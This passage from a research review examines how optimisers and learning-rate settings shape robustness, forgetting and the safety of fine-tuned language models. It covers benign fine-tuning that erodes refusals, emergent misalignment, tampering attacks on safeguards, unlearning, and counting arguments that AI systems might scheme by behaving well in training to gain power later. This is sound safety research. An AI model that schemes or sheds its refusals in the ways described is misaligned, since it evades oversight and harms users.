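*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) tested a different kind of shift, in which random noise or small adversarial changes are added to the test images. The researchers trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, which, like Adam, rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. The three methods produced similar accuracy on clean images, but the SGD models were nearly always the most accurate on the altered ones.

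On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SGD, RMSProp and Adam all had between 89.4% and 89.8% accuracy on clean images. With mild random noise, accuracy fell to 84.8% for SGD, 73.3% for RMSProp and 71.8% for Adam. The size of the gap varied widely between datasets and tests. With stronger noise on Caltech101, another image dataset, accuracy was 57.7% for SGD and 19.9% for Adam. On four of the seven datasets, however, RMSProp narrowly beat SGD in at least one test with the mildest perturbations.

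Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to image patterns that a classifier does not need. When they removed the weakest or finest-grained frequency components from the training images, more than half of the total, accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. They then added noise to one band of frequencies at a time. Noise in the lowest band, which carries the coarse structure of an image, harmed all the models about equally. Noise in higher bands harmed the Adam and RMSProp models much more than the others.

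The earlier linear example with the single training input (2, 1) shows how this can happen. Adding (1, −2), a direction absent from the training data, to an input leaves GD's prediction unchanged but lowers sign descent's by 1/3. In a linear model, the most that a perturbation of a given Euclidean length can change the prediction is proportional to the length of the weight vector. GD started from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution, so no other perfect fit is more robust in this sense.

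For each optimiser, Ma and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. They used no weight decay, trained for 200 epochs and averaged three runs. Under this protocol, the optimisers reach fairly similar accuracy on clean images but can differ in training loss, so some of the gap between them could come from how closely each one fitted the training data.

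SGD's advantage was much smaller in a pretrained vision transformer with only its final layers fine-tuned. With moderate noise, accuracy was 96.2% for SGD, 95.4% for RMSProp and 94.4% for Adam, so most of a fine-tuned model's robustness to noise may come from pretraining. Even a mild adversarial attack reduced accuracy to about 6% or less for all three optimisers.

These results are compatible with Adam's advantage on spurious features. In both cases, the Adam networks used more of the available features. This helps when the dominant feature is no longer predictive but the weaker ones still are, and it hurts when noise corrupts the weaker features but not the dominant one.

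### A comparison of 20,000 models

The broadest study's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the benchmark results. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models on image and text datasets. They compared the adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSProp with non-adaptive ones, namely plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and SGD with Nesterov momentum. The shifts included new backgrounds, a change from photographs to sketches, and comments about different demographic groups.

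The best non-adaptive model beat the best adaptive one under distribution shift on 10 of 12 tasks. This comparison slightly favours the non-adaptive group, which had three methods rather than two, but momentum SGD alone also beat Adam on 10 tasks. Several of those wins were tiny, such as 89.6% to 89.3% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Naganuma and colleagues picked the winners in that comparison by their performance on the shifted data, which a developer would not have. They therefore also picked the ten models of each kind with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. Among these models, the best non-adaptive method had the higher average on 11 of the 12 tasks.

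The selection method matters most for Colored MNIST, a digit task in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time. When models were chosen by their performance on the shifted data, the best RMSProp model scored 89% and the best Adam model 74%, while no non-adaptive model exceeded 41%. When models were chosen by ordinary validation accuracy, the top models for every optimiser averaged about 10% on this data. The successful adaptive models had apparently memorised noisy training labels, which by chance kept them from relying on colour. Developers who could see only the training domains would have rejected these models.

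Naganuma and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy on familiar data, not similar training loss. They grouped the models into accuracy bins ten percentage points wide, so two models in the same bin could still differ noticeably. In the highest bin for each task, the best average for a non-adaptive optimiser beat the best for an adaptive one on nine of 12 tasks.

The results on CivilComments conflict most directly with those of Vasudeva and colleagues. Among models chosen by validation performance, accuracy under shift averaged 50% for momentum SGD and 33% for Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite ranking, although both studies fine-tuned models from the BERT family.

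Learning rates could explain part of this. Naganuma and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.01 for every optimiser, while Vasudeva and colleagues settled on 0.00001, the bottom of that range, for Adam with small batches. If the first draws were uniform, as the paper's description suggests, fewer than 1% would have been below 0.0001. The search then concentrates on promising values, so Adam may still have had a fair chance, and its accuracy on familiar comments was about as high as SGD's. But Adam may have been at a disadvantage in Naganuma and colleagues' study, as SGD may have been in the other.

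The comparison also depends on which settings of Adam are allowed. With a large enough stabilising constant, Adam becomes SGD with momentum, so a sufficiently broad search over Adam's settings can never do worse than momentum SGD. Naganuma and colleagues note that an earlier comparison by Choi and colleagues allowed such values and found that well-tuned adaptive methods never fell behind on in-distribution data. Naganuma's team capped the constant at 0.001 to keep Adam adaptive. Their result therefore applies to Adam as developers normally use it, and a larger constant might remove the disadvantage.

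### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter even when the update rule stays the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on spurious features across several architectures, datasets and optimisers. In one dataset, each image contains a dim digit that determines the label and a bright digit that matches the dim one in all but 2.5% of the training images. Networks trained at higher rates relied more on the dim digit.

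Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect partly to confident mistakes on the conflicting images. Confidence could matter because, in a two-class problem with the logistic loss, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the logit has magnitude one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a network follows the bright digit with 70% confidence, the conflicting images contribute 0.025 × 0.7, or about 0.018, to the total magnitude, and the other images contribute 0.975 × 0.3, or about 0.29. At 99% confidence, the contributions are about 0.025 and 0.010, so the rare conflicting images dominate and push the network towards using the dim digit.

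This mechanism differs from the one in Wu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the direction of the remaining error on a fixed quadratic loss. In the calculation above, a large learning rate helps by making the network confident, which changes the balance of the gradients. The result is therefore evidence that step size can affect reliance on spurious features, but it does not confirm the eigenvalue theory.

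A high learning rate also makes training progress further in the same number of steps. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, most of the measured differences between learning rates disappeared at equal training loss. Runs therefore need to be compared at equal loss to tell whether a high learning rate creates a lasting preference for the core feature or only speeds up learning it.

### The same optimiser with a different seed

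Part of the difference between two runs comes from chance. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS, which is built from sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues later found similar underspecification in image and medical models.

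The large-batch results of Vasudeva and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the effects of optimiser and seed. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, then in a pool of runs split equally between SGD and Adam, the optimiser would account for about 9% of the variance in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 34% on CivilComments, 40% on CelebA and 52% on MultiNLI. Differences between runs of the same optimiser would account for the rest.

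These shares are imprecise because each average comes from only four or five runs, and chance differences between the averages tend to inflate the shares. They also depend on tuning. For MultiNLI with small batches, the share is 93%, mostly because SGD did much worse there. The choice of optimiser can therefore be a minor influence on worst-group accuracy, a major one, or nearly the only one, depending on the dataset and training set-up.

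On CelebA, the spread in results between runs with different seeds was also more than four times as large for Adam as for SGD. A developer who trained only one model could therefore get a worse result with Adam than with SGD, despite Adam's higher average.

### Architecture, data or optimiser

Some researchers doubt that the optimiser is the main reason neural networks generalise. A popular explanation is that they generalise because of the randomness of SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with full batches, which removes sampling noise. With careful tuning and an explicit penalty on large gradients, these networks were about as accurate as those trained with SGD. Sampling noise is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this dataset, though the penalty may have the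 same effect as the noise.

One method that Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* drew random parameter settings until one classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only for very small training sets, but there the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. Random search has no preferred path through parameter space, so its success suggests that, for these architectures and datasets, a large share of the settings that fit the training data also generalise well.

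Pascanu and colleagues place more importance on the optimiser. They accept that architecture and data matter, but argue that researchers should also design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, even if those optimisers are slower. They offer two examples, which they describe as closer to thought experiments than to new methods.

The first test concerns forgetting. Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones. Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how the gradients of different weights in a matrix vary together. Without its running averages, Shampoo takes the same step as idealised Muon. The researchers trained a small network on three tasks in sequence, each to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. They tuned each optimiser separately, stopped training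 on each task when test error was lowest, and used the same ten starting points for every optimiser. At the end, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy over the three tasks.

In a second experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, whereas with Shampoo it also kept some ability to recognise earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference, so large steps alone do not explain the forgetting under Adam.

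Pascanu and colleagues argue that Shampoo makes fewer wasteful movements and therefore stores each task in fewer dimensions, which leaves more room for later tasks. In the scrambled-pixel experiment, the Shampoo network's internal representations had a lower effective rank. But this explanation may not extend to larger models or related optimisers, since Ruan and colleagues found a higher effective rank in models trained with Muon than with Adam. The forgetting result is better supported than the explanation, although it comes from very small networks.

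The second example is an optimiser that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, where θ is the weight's current value and β is positive. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. For small steps, this has the same effect as writing each weight as a power of another parameter, as diagonal linear networks do. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, used that reparameterisation to train networks that still worked well after many small weights were removed. The advantage of the optimiser version is that developers can apply it to a pretrained model without changing the model's architecture.

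The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Geiping et al. and Chiang et al. mainly address accuracy on data like the training data, while Pascanu et al. are concerned with other properties, such as forgetting and sparsity, which can vary among networks of equal accuracy. Yu and Morozov's experiments fit both views. SGD and the quasi-Newton method had similar test losses when training stopped early, but when training continued, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training losses and generalised worse.

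In the patch task, networks with the same architecture, data and training loss differed by about 20 points when the patch colours changed. This conflicts with the claim that architecture and data determine everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Neither optimiser was generally more robust, since SGD resisted noise better and Adam resisted the misleading patch better.

The results on CivilComments still contradict each other. A new experiment could test this by tuning both optimisers equally thoroughly, including very low learning rates for Adam, and comparing the resulting models at the same training loss. It would also need more than four runs per optimiser, since four would give a standard error of about 1.6 points on a gap of 3.4, based on the spreads that Vasudeva and colleagues report for large batches.

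## Optimiser settings and the safety of fine-tuned language models

Developers fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at a particular task. The model has typically already learned to refuse harmful requests, but the new dataset rarely contains such requests, so the training loss does not measure whether the model still refuses them. Two optimiser settings could therefore produce models that do the new task equally well but refuse harmful requests at different rates.

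### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to make a language model refuse fewer harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples severely degraded a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. It reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

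Another common explanation is that a few training examples have gradients that conflict with refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that such examples can cause the damage, but that safety collapsed about as much without them. According to the paper, the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but changes in its late layers disrupt the link between that representation and a refusal.

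In emergent misalignment, the fine-tuning data are themselves harmful, but only in a narrow domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Forgetting may contribute here too, but the model also seems to generalise from the harmful examples.

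The earlier linear example, in which GD ended at (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent at (1/3, 1/3), shows how the choice of optimiser could affect refusal. Suppose a safe model starts with both weights at zero, and any change in the second weight damages refusal in proportion to the square of the change. Sign descent then does nearly three times as much damage as GD. If refusal instead depended on the first weight, GD would do more damage. The learning rate could also matter in a deep network or in a run that stops early.

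### Learning rate, batch size and gradient steps

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor settings cause much of the damage to safety from benign fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of gradient accumulation steps (how many batches' gradients the optimiser combines before each update). They always used AdamW, so the experiment compares settings of one optimiser.

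In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's assistant Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset. They then gave it 520 harmful requests and counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". The share of unsafe responses was 15.96% with the default settings and 4.62% with the best ones. Smaller learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation tended to lower the share.

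Whether the tuned model was equally useful depends on the test. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to general instructions from 1 to 10, it did slightly better than the default model, at 4.89 against 4.46. With another dataset, Alpaca, unsafe responses fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. The tuned models also did worse on complex but harmless prompts, as the results for three models fine-tuned on Dolly show:

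| Model | Unsafe responses, default | Unsafe responses, tuned | Score on harmless prompts, default | Score on harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3, 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse difficult prompts of any kind. The MT-Bench gain of 0.43 on Dolly is also uncertain, because the paper gives two scores for what appears to be the same default model, 3.88 and 4.46, which differ by more than the gain. On a harder set of harmful prompts designed to get around safeguards, tuning reduced the Llama model's unsafe responses only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

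Kim and colleagues gave the slower settings more epochs to compensate, but they compared task scores rather than training losses. A model could keep more of its refusals simply because it fitted the fine-tuning data less closely.

Small steps could preserve refusals simply by keeping the model's weights close to where they started, without any special role for the steepest or shallowest directions. Across Kim and colleagues' runs, models whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe responses. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where general performance was falling only slowly.

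They also propose keeping a running average of the weights, which reduced unsafe responses on Dolly to 2.7%. They say that this retains safety knowledge from the original model. However, in the best setting each update keeps only a quarter of the previous average, so after ten updates the original weights make up about one millionth of the average. If training instead continued from the average after each step, every step would be a quarter shorter. Neither interpretation of the method readily explains so large an improvement.

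Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well a model can keep its safety while it gains a new capability. The limits depend on factors such as how similar the safety data are to the original safety data. Tuning the optimiser can still help, because poor settings could reduce safety more than the trade-off requires, but it may be unable to remove the problem entirely.

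### How noisy the measurements are

A safety difference of a few percentage points between two fine-tuned models may be due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, evaluated 150 checkpoints from small Llama and Mistral models. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests.

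In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Random sampling of the output text added to the spread, so even repeated tests of a single checkpoint gave different results. The spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Kim and colleagues' main improvement, 11 points, is only slightly larger than that nine-point range, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests. The improvements of 50 points for Qwen and 31 for Phi are harder to attribute to chance, and all three models improved. Researchers would need to run several seeds to establish smaller differences, such as the one between 4.6% for the tuned Llama model and 2.7% for the running average.

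The scoring method adds another source of error. Kim and colleagues' list of safe phrases includes "Hello!" and "illegal", so a harmful answer containing either would count as safe. They also had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the average for the Llama model on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with tuning. This supports the direction of the result, though the change looks smaller on that scale.

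### Directions that matter for refusal

Distance alone cannot determine the damage if refusal is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly a model's response probabilities change as its weights move. They calculate F on examples of safe responses. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

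½ ΔᵀFΔ

This has the same form as the earlier formula for loss on new inputs, with F in place of U. Springer and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues of F were much larger than the rest, so most of the sensitivity lies in a few directions. (These are directions of high curvature, not the singular directions of the weight matrices that other fine-tuning studies track.)

One possible defence is to choose fine-tuning steps that avoid the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues show why a check at the start of training may not be enough. Let g be the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its curvature matrix. After a short time t, gradient flow has moved the weights by approximately

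−tg + ½t²Hg

Even if the gradient g has no component in a sensitive direction, its product with the Hessian, Hg, can have one. For example, if g is (1, 0) and H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, the second weight moves by about 0.05t² in training time t. If refusal is sensitive only to that weight, doubling the training time quadruples the movement and makes the damage, which is proportional to its square, 16 times as large. Because the damage grows with the fourth power of time, a steady process could look like a sudden failure.

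The steep directions in this theory are those of the safety loss, but the theorems about convergence directions concern the training loss, and a direction can be steep for one loss and almost flat for the other. Springer and colleagues also did not compare optimisers. Their theorem covers gradient flow, so AdamW or Muon could drift into the sensitive directions at a different rate.

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an "overlap score", ΔᵀFΔ, from a compressed version of the weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for harmful data and for bad medical or risky financial advice than for most benign data. However, the score did not clearly stand out for a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected by gradient matching, even though training on this set made models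 harmful.

The score also had no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. The score grows with the square of the size of the change, so some of its success may reflect how far each dataset moved the model. The experiments support a link between overlap and harm in full fine-tuning, but they do not test the predicted growth over time.

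### Learning-rate schedules and emergent misalignment

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a different learning-rate schedule could make the same model, trained on the same harmful data, less misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using LoRA. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after 5, 30 or 80 warmup steps in a run of about 300. Others raised and lowered it in cycles. According to the workshop abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, there were 29 schedules in total.

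A language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and agreement with human values. Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher score than the other. They call the largest score gap between such pairs the Max Score Difference. A large gap could mean that one schedule had led to a different solution, which fitted the financial advice at least as well but caused less harm elsewhere.

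| Test questions | Number | Max Score Difference, agreement with human values | Max Score Difference, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Harmful requests, subset | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmful requests, full set | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The gaps of 14 to 17 points appear only with 24 questions. On the harmful requests, the gap shrank as Zhang and colleagues added questions, so the short tests exaggerated it. The measure is also inflated by lucky runs, because it takes the largest gap among the qualifying pairs, and 29 runs form 406 pairs. Finding a maximum gap of only 2 points on 320 questions, despite so many comparisons, is good evidence that no schedule was much better than the rest at equal or lower loss.

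Training loss still predicted the outcome much better. On the 320 harmful requests, it correlated at 0.84 with scores for agreement with human values and at 0.75 with scores for harmlessness, so runs that fitted the harmful advice more closely were generally more misaligned. In separate experiments with several datasets and models, misalignment also usually increased as training loss fell.

The result has a narrow scope because the schedule experiment used one model and one dataset, trained only LoRA matrices and did not compare optimisers. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate also produced very similar loss curves, so the changes may have been too mild to alter the solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they may not have reached meaningfully different minima.

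Kim and colleagues' result may differ partly because the two groups compared their runs differently. Zhang and colleagues took training loss into account. Otherwise, settings that learned the harmful advice less well would have appeared safer. Kim and colleagues did not match losses, so their improvement could partly reflect weaker learning. The datasets also differ, since harm is part of what a model learns from the risky financial advice, whereas with Dolly it is a side effect that gentler training might avoid.

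### Changing the optimiser itself

Several studies compare optimisers directly, but they measure forgetting of general text or skills rather than refusal. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget less when full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. When the optimiser stayed the same across both stages, Muon gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than AdamW on general instructions, but the two were about equal on mathematics and code.

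*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also found that matching the pretraining optimiser helped when fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model pretrained with AdamW. After fine-tuning on four datasets, the average loss on general web text was 3.30 with AdamW and 3.37 to 3.42 with Muon and its variants. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the ranking of models pretrained with the two optimisers also depends on the amount of pretraining data. If lost refusals are a form of forgetting, the best optimiser for keeping them may depend on how the developer pretrained the model.

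*TamperBench* (2026) reports that a wider choice of optimisers made little difference to deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, while more training data made the attacks somewhat stronger.

The optimiser's effect is clearest in unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books or dangerous knowledge. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning objective the same and compared Adam with Sophia, which also uses estimates of curvature, and with versions of Adam that compress each update. The most compressed version keeps only the update's sign.

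Straight after training, these optimisers had removed about the same amount of memorised text. The researchers then stored each model's weights in a 4-bit format, a common way to save memory. More of the text came back in the models trained with Adam and Sophia than in those trained with the sign-based version.

Lang and colleagues suggest that compressed updates make a model tolerant of changes to its weights. But compressing an update does not put the weights on the coarse grid that the 4-bit format uses. The sign-based optimiser may instead have moved the weights further, since rounding is more likely to erase small changes. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that higher learning rates also help unlearning survive 4-bit storage. If so, large steps could reduce safety in benign fine-tuning, where moving away from the starting model can destroy its safe behaviour, but improve it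 in unlearning, where the movement removes the dangerous knowledge.

Zeroth-order optimisation differed more from Adam. This method estimates the slope in a random direction u by comparing the loss at two nearby points:

[f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu)] / 2μ

where f is the loss, θ the weights and μ a small distance. It initially removed less of the unwanted material and did more damage to the model's other knowledge. But the removal lasted better, both after 4-bit storage and after 100 steps of retraining on some of the forgotten text. Sign-based methods beat Adam only occasionally in the retraining test.

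Lang and colleagues tested whether the optimisers had reached different solutions by evaluating models whose weights lay on the straight line between two trained models. Performance stayed steady between the Adam and sign-based models but not between the Adam and zeroth-order models. They conclude that the zeroth-order run reached a separate basin, or low-loss region.

A possible reason is that zeroth-order steps follow, on average, the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. Smoothing adds a term that grows with the curvature. This term is constant on a quadratic loss and so cannot move the minimum, but in a deep network, where curvature varies, it favours flatter regions. The eigenvalue theorems therefore would not predict this effect.

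These experiments show that the optimiser can affect how long a safety measure lasts. However, the zeroth-order method produced a more durable but initially worse result, so the comparison was not between equally good fits. Lang and colleagues changed the models' weights after training, whereas a distribution shift changes the inputs, so the result may not apply to how an unmodified model handles unfamiliar harmful requests.

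### How much the data matter

Changing the data can matter at least as much as changing the settings. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with a similar number of examples from ORCA, another benign instruction dataset, unsafe responses fell from 15.96% to zero and the MT-Bench score rose. They could not fully explain the difference, because ORCA was only slightly more similar to safety data than Dolly.

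To isolate the effect of the answers in the training data, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that the Llama model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these answers did far less harm than fine-tuning on the originals, although both sets of answers were benign. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content in the data causes more of the damage than the process of fine-tuning does.

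Training data can also improve safety. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turns down an unethical way to reach its goal. This only reduced misaligned behaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the values behind the decision. Both datasets showed the AI acting well, so the explanations accounted for most of the improvement.

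With about 85 million tokens of such examples, the rate fell to about 1%. The dataset of advice to users matched this with only three million tokens. But the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised the advice to match Anthropic's written principles. These percentages aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues', because the models and tests were different. Still, developers who tune only the optimiser would miss improvements of this size.

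### Arguments about scheming

Some arguments that AI systems will scheme (behave well in training to gain power later) also appeal to SGD's inductive bias. A simple counting argument holds that many possible goals would lead a model to scheme and few would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument, which they take from a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith. They object to treating the possible outcomes as equally likely, and argue that similar reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training data instead of generalising. Critics of their paper point out that Carlsmith does not endorse the simple version, and that a sound argument would have to give simpler goals more weight. Carlsmith favours a looser version, in which uncertainty about the goals that SGD prefers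 is itself a reason to take scheming seriously. A separate argument claims that SGD prefers simple goals and that schemers can have simpler goals than other models. None of these arguments rests on the eigenvalue results, because the arguments concern which solution training reaches, whereas the theorems describe the error that remains on the way to a given solution.
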